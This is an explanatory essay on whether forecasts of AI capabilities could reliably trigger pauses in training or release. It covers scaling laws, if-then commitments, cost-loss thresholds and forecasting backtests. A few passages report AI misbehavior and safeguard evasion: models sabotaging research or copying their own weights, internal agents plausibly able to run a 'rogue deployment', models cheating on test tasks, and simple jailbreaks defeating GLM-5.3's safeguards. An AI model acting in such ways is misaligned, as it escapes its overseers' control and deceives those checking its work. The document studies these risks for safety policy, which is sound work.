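# Can AI capability forecasts become reliable enough to gate training and release?

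## Forecasts, thresholds and if-then commitments: the background

An AI capability forecast is a prediction of what a model will be able to do, made before anyone can test the model itself. Companies use such predictions to plan their spending and research. Some AI safety proposals would also require a company to stop training a model, or hold back its release, if a forecast showed that the model would soon have a dangerous capability and the company lacked suitable protections. Helping a novice build a biological weapon is one such capability.

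A *gate* is a decision point where training, internal use or release goes ahead only if a stated condition holds. The leading AI companies already have gates, which depend mainly on *evaluations*, tests of what an existing model can do. Examples include a set of virology exam questions and a staged break-in to a practice computer network. An evaluation can find a dangerous ability only once a model has it, and by then a thief could copy the model and the company's own staff may already be using it. A forecast would come earlier, but it would be useful only if people could trust it.

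### How companies build a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Companies build them in stages, starting with *pretraining*. Engineers run an enormous quantity of text through a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. At each step the network predicts the next piece of text, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The average error is called the *pretraining loss*.

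Loss falls in a fairly regular pattern as developers add computing power and data. A *scaling law* is a formula fitted to such a pattern. One common form is L = E + A·C^(−α), where L is the loss, C is the computing power, E is the loss that would remain however much computing power was added, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. If α were 0.05, ten times the computing power would cut the part of the loss above E by about 11%.

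Researchers also fit formulas to test scores, but individual abilities can improve less smoothly than loss. *Emergence* is a rise from chance-level to better-than-chance performance on a task once models pass some scale. For example, the smaller models in a family might all score about 25% on four-option questions, the score expected from guessing, while a larger one scores 60%. A line drawn through the smaller models' scores would have predicted about 25% for the larger one.

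*Post-training* follows pretraining. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever earned a reward, such as computer code that passed its checks. At this stage, developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. Post-training can add a lot of ability with little extra training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) attributes the company's faster pace of releases to advances in reasoning that could unlock new abilities with less training than before.

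The company then deploys the model, often to its own staff first and later to the public. Increasingly, it deploys the model as an *agent*, with software that lets the model run code, use websites and work on a long task over many steps. Better software can make the same weights more capable even after training ends. A forecaster therefore has to predict the effects of post-training and tools as well as pretraining.

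### What counts as a dangerous capability

A dangerous capability is one that could lead to severe harm without safeguards. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks capabilities in three areas, each with two levels, High and Critical.

In biology, a model reaches the High level if it can meaningfully help a novice with only a basic technical background create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI has treated both GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as High in this area. In hacking, one way a model can reach the Critical level is by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turning them into working attacks without human help. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra that September, the model was the company's first to reach Critical in hacking.

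The automation of AI research is an unusual case because the ability does no direct damage. The worry is that it would speed up AI progress so much that new dangers would appear faster than people could find them. One of OpenAI's markers for the Critical level is an AI system that produces a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains this for several months. It is also hard to tell how close a model is to such a threshold. Anthropic (2026) judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's own threshold for AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming more difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

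### Red lines, warning thresholds and buffers

The *red line*, which company documents often call a capability threshold, is the level of a dangerous ability at which the agreed safeguards must already be in place. For hacking, it might be the ability to break into well-defended networks unaided. To act before a model crosses the red line, companies also set a *warning threshold*, a lower and measurable level that triggers action first. A model might reach it by solving half of a set of practice hacking exercises.

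The distance between the alarm and the red line is the *buffer*, which people can measure in test scores, computing power or time. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) aimed for a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods, and planned to test after every fourfold increase. A model's effective compute could therefore grow fourfold between two tests, and the model could trip the alarm at the second test while still short of the red line.

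All this depends on *elicitation*, the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. A model that fails a hacking exercise on its first try may succeed if the testers give it better tools and a hundred attempts. Anthropic accounted for this in its definition of the next danger level, which included any model whose relevant abilities could be brought out by extra post-training costing less than 1% of the total training bill. But when the company reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. Still, a forecaster who fits a trend to underestimated scores will carry the error into the prediction.

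### The if-then idea

In September 2023, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) publicly set out the scheme that combines these pieces. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, proposed that each developer state what level of AI ability it could handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would stop scaling up until those protections improved. Anthropic published its policy that same month. OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), and Google DeepMind had its own framework by mid-2024. All three companies have since revised these documents, and Anthropic's had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

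Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, described their general form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In an *if-then commitment*, a developer promises to have safeguards Y in place if a model has ability X, and to delay release or further development if necessary. The appeal is partly political, because people who expect the danger next year and people who never expect it can sign the same promise. The second group expects to have to do little beyond the testing.

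METR had made the same argument, on the condition that the evaluations were "sufficiently accurate". It saw no guarantee that anyone could build measures that reliably caught early warning signs without constantly raising false alarms. False alarms do harm because dangerous and useful abilities often come together. A model that could help with a bioweapon would probably be good at medical research too. A forecast would also need to catch real dangers without constant false alarms, and to do so further in advance.

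Which abilities should go in the place of X? Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, remarked that the companies had published their thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them. He offered six candidates of his own, which he called tripwires:

- advising a non-expert on how to produce and release a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon;
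- enabling a moderately resourced state to deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind;
- raising a moderately resourced state's hacking operations to the level of the top intelligence services;
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws;
- making professional persuasion, such as political campaigning, dramatically more effective per dollar;
- automating AI research, or dramatically accelerating it.

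Karnofsky chose the capabilities on his list by five criteria. Each had to have a plausible route to harm, the potential to cause tens or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and safeguards difficult enough to need advance preparation. Each also had to be described concretely enough to guide the design of a demanding test, and had to be something that might arrive relatively soon. The last criterion is itself a very loose forecast, and Karnofsky called predictions of this sort "a fraught exercise". He presented the list as a sketch based on conversations with specialists and rough damage estimates. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

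### One commitment worked through

The Carnegie Endowment primer works through the first of these tripwires in full. Its hypothetical attacker has a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. The model crosses the red line if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

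The ideal test would be to recruit such people and see whether they succeeded, but that is out of the question. A laboratory trial is more feasible. Volunteers would attempt harmless tasks of similar difficulty, some with the model's help and some without, and the difference between the groups' results is the *uplift*. Trials like this are slow and expensive, so in 2024 developers mostly relied on easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to be a good adviser on weapons, but a model that answers them all may still be a poor one. Once models improve enough to pass the easy tests, the results are neither reassuring nor clear evidence of danger. Karnofsky wanted developers to have *limit evals* ready by then, his term for the hardest and most realistic tests that anyone could in principle run.

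Under this red line, the developer must release the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the advice, even with jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around refusals). It must also store the weights securely enough that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the refusal training.

If the developer can't do this, it should not release or even keep the model, and in practice it would probably have to pause development at the first warning signs. Anthropic described such a procedure in 2023. If a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards for the next level were ready, the company would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, the company would write a better test before resuming. If the model was close to the red line, training would wait for the safeguards.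 If the model had already crossed that line, the company would lock down the weights immediately, and senior staff would consider deleting them.

Something similar happened at OpenAI in August 2026, over hacking capabilities. Astra, then unreleased, did well enough in early tests that the company could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them, as it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Astra results and a separate security incident involving the AI company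 Hugging Face. It released Astra on September 3.

### Before training, during training, or after

In the Astra case, the trigger was a test of an existing model. A forecast could also serve as the trigger, and a company could make one at two points.

Before training starts, forecasters have the results of earlier models, the planned computing power and the scaling laws they trust. A forecast at this stage offers the most *lead time*, the time between a usable forecast and the event it predicts. Developers could use it to avoid creating a dangerous model. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for such a forecast before each training run, including the likelihood that the model would reach the next danger level. But Anthropic described these forecasts as "not hard commitments". They were meant to inform executives and the board, and no gate depended on them.

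During training, the company can update the forecast with measurements of the partly trained model, when it has more evidence but less time. OpenAI's first framework describes a hypothetical case in which staff discover a much better way of prompting models, revise their estimates, and project that a model still in training will reach the Critical level in hacking within six months. Under the framework's rules, OpenAI would stop training until it had adequate safeguards. So at least one company has put in writing a rule under which a forecast alone can stop training.

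In practice, companies seem to have used forecasts more modestly. In June 2025 OpenAI executives said they expected upcoming models to reach a high level of biological risk, and Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that the company was stepping up its testing as a result. The forecast gave OpenAI time to prepare, but the decision about any particular model still depended on the evaluations.

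Could companies rely on either forecast, the one before training or the one during it, as they now rely on the test? Anthropic has already faced a version of this problem. In its first-year review, it admitted that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently predict one. It had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. The company considered this a minimal risk while abilities were improving fairly smoothly, but thought that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

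A forecast can be right about average scores and wrong about the one ability that a gate concerns, so a good general forecasting record would not show that forecasts are reliable enough for gating. OpenAI noted in 2023 that abilities in different areas do not necessarily improve at the same rate, which is why it set a separate trigger for each area. Suppose that forecasters predict an average of 60% across twenty tests, and the finished model averages 62%. The whole two-point error could come from a single hacking test, on which they predicted 20% and the model scored 60%.

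## When a gate must decide, and how accurate its forecast must be

How accurate a forecast must be depends on what a company can still change when it gets the forecast. The company can decide not to build a dangerous model before training starts, but it can no longer control the model once it has published the weights.

### Five decision points

Just before pretraining starts, there is no model yet to steal or misuse. The company can still change the size of the run, the start date, the security of the data center and the training text, for instance by leaving out papers on dangerous viruses. But the forecast has to cover the finished model's abilities many months later, after post-training that the engineers have not yet designed and with tools they have not yet built.

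Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, listed what a company could tell its government at this point. The list includes the expected dates and computing power of the run, a description of the data, and the expected level of ability, including whether the model will approach a risk threshold. Scaling laws link several of these items, so officials could check them against each other. For example, they could question a company that planned an enormous run but predicted no gain in ability. Sixteen companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to assess risks before and during training, as appropriate, so Belfield reasoned that they should already have such predictions.

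At a checkpoint during the run, the company has used part of its computing budget and holds partly trained weights that a thief could steal. It can still pause, stop, change the remaining data or tighten security. It needs a narrower prediction of whether the model could cross the red line before the next checkpoint, allowing for what post-training would add. Belfield wanted companies to keep monitoring during training because even the best predictions from computing power and data will sometimes miss surprises.

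Once training ends, testers can examine the model itself. Before opening it to most of the staff, the company can limit who uses it, withhold some tools and set up monitoring. The forecast now has to cover what the model could do in real use beyond what the tests showed, since employees may soon find better prompts and software than the testers had.

Many company policies have focused on the decision to release a model to the public. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argued that this was too late. A powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company, unlike a car, which can be crash-tested just before sale because the main risk is to the people who buy it. Criminals or spies could steal the model, employees could misuse it, and it could pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying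 its own weights elsewhere. Training is also harder to undo than use. A company can end misuse through its service by switching off access, but the weights on its servers remain worth stealing.

METR therefore wanted companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it and, at a minimum, to test for dangerous ones before wide internal use. It accepted that tests before release prevent many harms, and that keeping a model secret gives some protection against theft. Some evidence has since supported its argument. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge.

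Public release gives far more people access to the model, and many of them will look for new uses and jailbreaks. The company can still watch for misuse, ban users, repair its safeguards and withdraw the model. A forecast for this gate must estimate what determined users will get the model to do despite the safeguards, for as long as the company offers it.

A company that releases a model's weights gives up all of these remedies permanently, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) pointed out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Anyone can copy the files, remove the refusal training and run the model where nobody can monitor it. The forecast must therefore allow for every improvement anyone might make to the model in the years ahead.

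The Chinese company Z.ai faced this decision in August 2026. It said its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). After the release, when Z.ai could no longer recall the weights, Anthropic researchers tested the model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but AISI had also found earlier open-weight models "largely unimpeded by safeguards".

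### How much warning a company needs

A company needs enough lead time to confirm the danger and prepare for it. Testing is the quicker step. METR's standard set of software tasks involves about 1,000 attempts by the model, which in theory take a day. In practice, they take at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, because equipment breaks, tasks need repair, and reviewers must check whether the model cheated. Broader assessments take longer. METR's study of agents inside the four companies had a one-month window, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

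Tests also tend to reveal an ability some time after the model has acquired it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this delay. They placed all dangers on a single scale. A model has a true level y, and the testers' estimate is the highest level at which any test succeeded in detecting the ability. Tests can miss an ability but never report one that is absent, so the estimate is a lower bound. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, with sensitivity k, the chance that they have revealed a crossing of the red line y* is

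1 − e^(−k(y − y*)).

This chance is zero at the red line. With k = 0.2, it reaches 63% when the model is 5 points past the line and 95% when it is 15 points past. Better tests raise k and shorten the delay. But under these assumptions, testers who wait for a positive result at the red line will always be late, which is one reason to set a warning threshold below the line.

Human trials last at least as long as the task they imitate. Karnofsky's hypothetical attacker had six months, so a trial that gave volunteers the same amount of time would take six months, plus the time to recruit them and analyze the results. A shorter trial would not show what an attacker could do in the full six months.

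The time needed for misuse safeguards varies. Z.ai allowed two weeks, and the results suggest it needed longer or a different approach. A company that already has filters and monitoring may only have to adapt them.

Security against theft by a foreign state takes far longer. A 2024 report for the research organization RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels. Level 1 keeps out amateurs, and level 5 might withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. According to the trade publication SecurityWeek, the report suggested that the necessary measures could take five years to put in place. Some of them depend on hardware that nobody had yet developed. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since drafted requirements for level 5. Its web edition gives 2028 or 2029 as the target and starts with buildings, hardware and staff,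 which companies must plan years ahead. In an undated talk, *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were just finishing level 2 and moving to level 3.

A forecast made at the start of pretraining gives a company at most about nine months' notice of the finished model, and less if the dangerous ability appears partway through. Epoch AI, a research group, found that frontier training runs had been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, but it calculated that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a company that waits can start with better chips and methods.

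Nine months is ample for software tests and may be enough for a human trial. But if state-level security takes three years to build, the company must start work 27 months before a nine-month run begins to have it ready by the end. At that point nobody has designed the model, so nobody can make a forecast about it in particular. The company would have to spend heavily based on a much rougher prediction of how capable its models will be in two or three years. If it waited for the gate, it could only postpone the run.

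### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters have a rule for when a warning justifies action. Suppose a city can salt its roads for $10,000, and ice on untreated roads would cause $200,000 in damage. If the chance of ice is p, doing nothing costs p × $200,000 on average, so salting is cheaper whenever p is above 10,000/200,000, or 5%. In general, if acting costs C and avoids a loss of L, acting is worthwhile when p > C/L.

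For a gate, C is the cost of delaying a model, and L is the average loss the delay would prevent if the model crossed the red line. If L is 50 times C, the company should delay at any probability above 2%. At 3%, it should delay even though 97 of every 100 such delays would turn out to be unnecessary.

The ratio of the cost of delay to the expected loss is very uncertain. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose a delay costs $1 billion and a disaster would cost $200 billion. If every unprotected crossing led to disaster, the company should act once the probability of a crossing reaches 0.5%. If only one crossing in ten did, the average loss would be $20 billion and the company should act at 5%. Two forecasters who agree on a model's future abilities could therefore disagree about whether to train it, because they expect different losses.

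### How many alarms would be false

Crossings are probably rare compared with training runs, and this makes most alarms false even when the forecasts are fairly good. Take 20 runs, of which 2 cross the red line. Forecasters raise an alarm before 90% of the crossings, and also before 20% of the runs that stay below the line. On average, the results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
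| Model crosses the red line | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Model stays below it | 3.6 | 14.4 | 18 |
| Total | 5.4 | 14.6 | 20 |

Of the 5.4 alarms, 3.6 are false. The chance of a crossing is one in three (1.8/5.4) after an alarm and about 1.4% (0.2/14.6) without one.

These forecasts are good enough, though only just, if a miss is 50 times as bad as a delay. With each delay counted as one unit of loss, delaying none of the runs gives a loss of 100 units, and delaying all of them gives 20. Following the forecasts gives 15.4, made up of 5.4 for the delays and 10 for the occasional miss. Perfect forecasts would give 2. Compared with delaying every run, these forecasts save about a quarter of what perfect ones would.

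Without a forecast, each run has a 10% chance of crossing, above the 2% threshold, so a cautious company would delay them all. The saving comes from the 14.6 runs that the forecasters clear to go ahead.

The same forecasts become useless once a miss is more than about 73 times as bad as a delay. A 1.4% risk is then too high, and the company should delay every run whatever the forecasters say. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the forecasters would have to catch about 99.3% of crossings, with the same rate of false alarms, before it made sense to rely on them. For the worst dangers, then, the miss rate is the demanding part of the standard, because a forecast that clears a model has to be right almost every time.

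### Who pays for a false alarm

The company bears most of the losses from a delay, through idle equipment and lost sales, though its customers also go without a useful model. If the company skips the delay and the danger is real, most of the harm falls on other people. Suppose that a missed danger would be 50 times as harmful as a delay for the public, but only 5 times as harmful for the company. The company would then prefer to wait only if the probability of danger were above 20%, while the public would want it to wait at anything above 2%.

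An alarm could be especially disruptive for small companies. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), METR's policy director, relayed the concern that a 30-person startup might have to stop its research and put the whole team on security. Painter also saw an advantage in the threat of a halt, because managers who know that missing safeguards could hold up their next model hire more people to work on safeguards now.

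A company under competitive pressure might not act on a forecast. According to Bova and colleagues, competition can undermine testing by keeping companies from building up good tests or from acting on good results. Both problems would apply to forecasts. OpenAI did pause work in August 2026, but it already had a model with alarming test scores. Stopping because of a forecast that is wrong two times in three would be much harder to justify to investors and staff, even where the cost-loss rule supports it. Forecasters inside the company would also feel the pressure. If the threshold were 2%, an estimate of 2.1% rather than 1.9% could cost the company a billion dollars, and nobody could show which was right.

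### Checking the forecasters with few crossings

The cost-loss rule works only if the probabilities are *calibrated*, so that events given a 10% chance, for example, happen 10% of the time. Weather forecasters can check their calibration within months because they make predictions every day and soon learn whether it rained, but red-line crossings are too rare for AI forecasters to do the same.

Suppose forecasters give each of 20 runs a 10% chance of crossing the threshold, and 2 of them cross it. The observed rate matches the forecast, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends from about 1% to 32%. Two crossings are also too few to confirm that the forecasters detect crossings reliably, because forecasters who catch only half of all crossings would still catch both a quarter of the time.

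Low probabilities matter most, since they let a run go ahead, and they are also the hardest to check. To be 95% confident that cleared runs have less than a 2% chance of crossing, a company would need to see 149 cleared runs in a row with no crossings. To show with the same confidence that the chance is below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000. These figures assume that the runs are independent, but a company's successive models share data, methods and staff, so one mistaken assumption could make many forecasts wrong at once.

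Acting on alarms leaves even fewer forecasts that can be checked against outcomes. If a company cancels a training run because of an alarm, nobody learns whether the model would have crossed the threshold. If the company only postpones the run, it can still find out by later training the same model and testing it thoroughly.

One remedy is to score forecasters on harmless milestones that models pass often, such as a rise from 30% to 40% on a set of hacking exercises. This would expose bad forecasters fairly quickly. Forecasters who do well on these milestones might still do worse at the red line, where the tasks are harder and there are fewer earlier results to learn from. Calibration alone is also not enough. In the 20-run example, someone who gave every run a 10% chance would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the company choose which runs to delay.

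### How long a delay remains useful

A delay at one company avoids a loss only while nobody else offers a similar model. Open-weight models put one limit on how long that lasts. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it will grow daily until a stronger open-weight model appears. Using a different index of general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

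In hacking, the gap seems somewhat wider. AISI put it at four to seven months for the leading open-weight models of mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation similarly found, in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), that the model's hacking skills matched those of a closed model released four months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. The three estimates come from different tests, so Barry's higher figure does not necessarily mean that the gap has widened.

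Raschka measured the lag from public release and noted that companies may have had equally good models in private earlier. A gate on training or internal use could therefore give somewhat more than 93 days before open-weight models catch up, but it might give almost no time before other closed models do. In *The Epoch Brief* in October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as joint leaders on Epoch AI's index. If either company had held its model back, the other's would still have been available.

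Even a delay of a few months can be useful. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues described this as a head start on attackers, who gained access to a comparable model when GLM-5.3 arrived. But a temporary head start prevents only part of the loss, which raises the probability at which the cost-loss rule favors delay. If a miss would do 50 times as much harm as a delay, but delaying prevents only half of that harm, the threshold rises from 2% to 4%.

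METR's original proposal for if-then commitments included an escape clause for a company that believes others have already made the risk intolerably high. If stopping would be worse than continuing, the company may continue, but it must warn the authorities, press for government intervention and tell its staff and the public that the danger is now real. Painter thought in 2025 that companies still had to work out exactly what this would require of them.

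## Statistical fits across existing models

Hundreds of language models have public test scores. Looking for patterns in those scores is the cheapest way to forecast, because it takes no new training runs. But developers get very different results from the same computing power. Llama 2 7B and Phi-1.5, two small open-weight models, both score about 44% on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, yet Phi-1.5 took only about one-seventieth of the computing power to train. OPT-66B took nearly as much as Llama 2 7B and scores 27%, barely better than guessing. A single curve relating computing power to score would fit these models badly. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected these figures and proposed a forecasting method that accounts for the differences between developers.

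### From a table of scores to a prediction

The observational scaling law method starts with a table of test scores. The rows are 77 models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models that one developer trained in much the same way at different sizes. The columns are eight standard tests of knowledge, common sense, math, programming and similar skills.

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so a few numbers can summarize each model's scores. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combinations of test scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first component is roughly an average of all the tests and accounts for nearly 80% of the variation. The second gives more weight to math and coding, and the third mainly reflects programming. Together the three account for about 97%, so three numbers, written S_m, can stand in for model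 m's eight scores.

Within a family f, these components rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power C:

S_m ≈ θ_f · log(C_m) + ν_f

The slope θ_f and the starting level ν_f differ between families, which is how the method allows for both Phi-1.5 and OPT-66B. A second formula links the components to the accuracy Y on some other task, through an S-shaped curve:

Y_m ≈ σ(β · S_m + α), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

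The constants β and α are the same for every family, so the fit can use dozens of models instead of the three to five in a typical family.

An S-curve is almost flat at the bottom and steep in the middle, so steady progress can look like a sudden jump. For accuracy (Y) on a word-unscrambling task, Ruan and colleagues fitted the S-curve Y = σ(2.00 · log₁₀C − 6.11), where C is the computing power, in units of 10²¹ operations, that a Llama 2 model would need to match the model in question. The formula gives an accuracy of 1% at C = 8.4, then 9%, 44% and 85% after three successive tenfold increases in C, although the quantity inside the parentheses rises by exactly 2 each time.

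To check the method, the researchers fitted most of their curves to 47 models that used no more computing power than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. On tasks that earlier work had labeled emergent, predictions based on the components had much smaller errors than those based on computing power. The researchers also used the results of weaker models to predict GPT-4's scores on two collections of agent tasks. But on one of these collections, the curve somewhat underestimated the strongest models when the researchers held back a larger share of the models from the fit.

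The researchers also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 as predictions about future models. By September, they could check the predictions against 20 newly released models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions were accurate on the four emergent tasks the researchers had highlighted. On a set of school math problems, the prediction for plain prompting was "a bit off", but still better than one based on computing power.

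This is a good record, but on an easier problem than the one a company faces before training. Ruan and colleagues predicted a new model's accuracy at unscrambling words from that model's own scores on the standard tests, which are available only once there is a model to test. A prediction before training has to use the first formula, whose constants θ_f and ν_f are unknown for a new family until someone has trained and tested several of its members. Using an older family's constants can give badly wrong predictions. OPT-1.3B took slightly more computing power to train than Phi-1.5 and scored 25% on MMLU, so forecasters who relied on the OPT family would have wrongly expected Phi-1.5 to do no better than guessing.

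Even within one model family, the performance of smaller models is an uncertain guide to that of larger ones. Ruan and colleagues found that accurate extrapolation from computing power within one family typically took at least five models. They tried it with two families, and for each family the extrapolation worked on one task and failed on another.

### Cheap substitutes for agent tests

Predicting a model's score on one test from its results on another is still useful once the model exists, because a full agent test of one model can cost thousands of dollars and take days. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tried to replace each of four agent tests with 100 quick questions.

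The researchers drew the questions from 19 ordinary tests, choosing ones on which 14 recent models' results tracked their agent scores. A linear formula then turned a model's answers into a predicted agent score. To check the method, they left out each model in turn, chose the questions and fitted the formula using the other 13, and predicted the missing model's score. The predictions were off by an average of 3.8 percentage points, and the method cost less than 1% as much as the full tests.

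Because the proxy costs so little to run, a company could check a model every few days during training and save the full agent test for checkpoints that came near a warning threshold. The researchers suggested using it to monitor checkpoints, but they studied only 14 finished models. They also did not try to predict hacking or biology capabilities. Three of their four agent tests concern software, and the fourth consists of questions that require web browsing and other tools.

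The proxy was also worse at ranking models than its low average error suggests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the error was only 2.1 points, but the correlation between predicted and true rankings was a moderate 0.67. The models' scores were probably so similar that even a rough guess would have been close. A gate needs the proxy to identify the unusual model, and a low average error across similar models is weak evidence that it can.

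Another reason for caution is that SWE-Bench Verified is a text-only test, but 65 of the 100 questions in its proxy tested visual understanding. They were selected because they separated the stronger of the 14 reference models from the weaker ones. If a developer improved a model's coding but not its vision, its SWE-Bench Verified score could rise while its proxy score barely moved. Song and colleagues acknowledged that errors may grow for models unlike these 14, and recommended updating the reference set regularly.

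### Forecasting the best score on a future date

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted the best score that any model would have reached by a given date, rather than the score of a particular model, which avoided the need to test a new family. They compared six methods, each starting from either computing power or release date. Two predicted the test score directly with an S-curve. The other four first used a straight line to predict a general measure of ability, then an S-curve to convert that measure into a test score.

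The two general measures were the first principal component and the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. Elo ratings come from chess, where a player's rating rises with each win, and by more if the opponent was stronger.

The researchers backtested all six methods on 38 models and six tests. They sorted the models into four groups by release date. For each group after the first, they fitted each method to all the earlier groups and predicted the scores of the group's leading models. The table gives the typical error (root mean square), where 0.1 means 10 percentage points.

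| Intermediate measure | Starting from computing power | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The best method used release date to predict a principal component, then used that component to predict the test score, with a typical error of about 8 points. Using Elo as the intermediate step came second, at 9.5. Release date did better than computing power in the two-step methods, and Pimpale and colleagues suggested that this is because the date reflects better training methods as well as larger training runs. But few models were at the frontier in each period, and some of the test windows covered only two months, so the backtest gives little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

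The actual forecasts used Elo ratings because almost every leading model had one, while companies had mostly stopped publishing how much computing power they used. The forecasts covered SWE-Bench Verified and two benchmarks of harder-to-classify skills, Cybench and RE-Bench. Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, with scores scaled so that 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of human experts.

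Elicitation made a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-Bench problems with simple software that gave it a command line, Python and a file editor. The best public system built on the same model solved 62%. The researchers therefore made a low forecast from results with the simple software, and a high one that also included the best published results. For RE-Bench they had only METR's scores, which involved little elicitation, so they made no high forecast.

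### How the forecasts turned out

The forecasts were for January 2026. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* lists the best scores models had reached by the end of December 2025, so readers can check the forecasts against those scores.

| Test | Low forecast | High forecast | Best score reached | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% | High forecast 6 points too high |
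| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% | High forecast 16 points too low |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.13 | Low forecast 0.40 too low |

The best published scores come from well-elicited systems, so they are a fair check on the high forecasts but not on the low ones. The two high forecasts had a typical error of about 12 points, compared with 9.5 in the backtest.

Progress on SWE-Bench Verified was slower than the trend implied. Other forecasters also overestimated progress. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, its *AI 2027* scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%.

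The Cybench miss was larger and in the more dangerous direction, with a forecast of 66% and an actual best score of 82%. Pimpale and colleagues had noticed that their low and high forecasts for this test were close together, and thought this was because few people had yet tried hard to elicit good results on it. If so, the scores behind the "high" forecast were themselves too low. A company with a warning threshold of 75% on Cybench would have wrongly expected the next model to stay below it.

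RE-Bench is harder to judge because part of the gap between the forecast and the result may come from better elicitation. Still, the best score at the end of 2024 was about 0.61. The forecast implied a gain of 0.12 over the following year, and the actual gain was 0.52. The true best score might be higher still, since the 1.13 comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thought other leading models might have done better.

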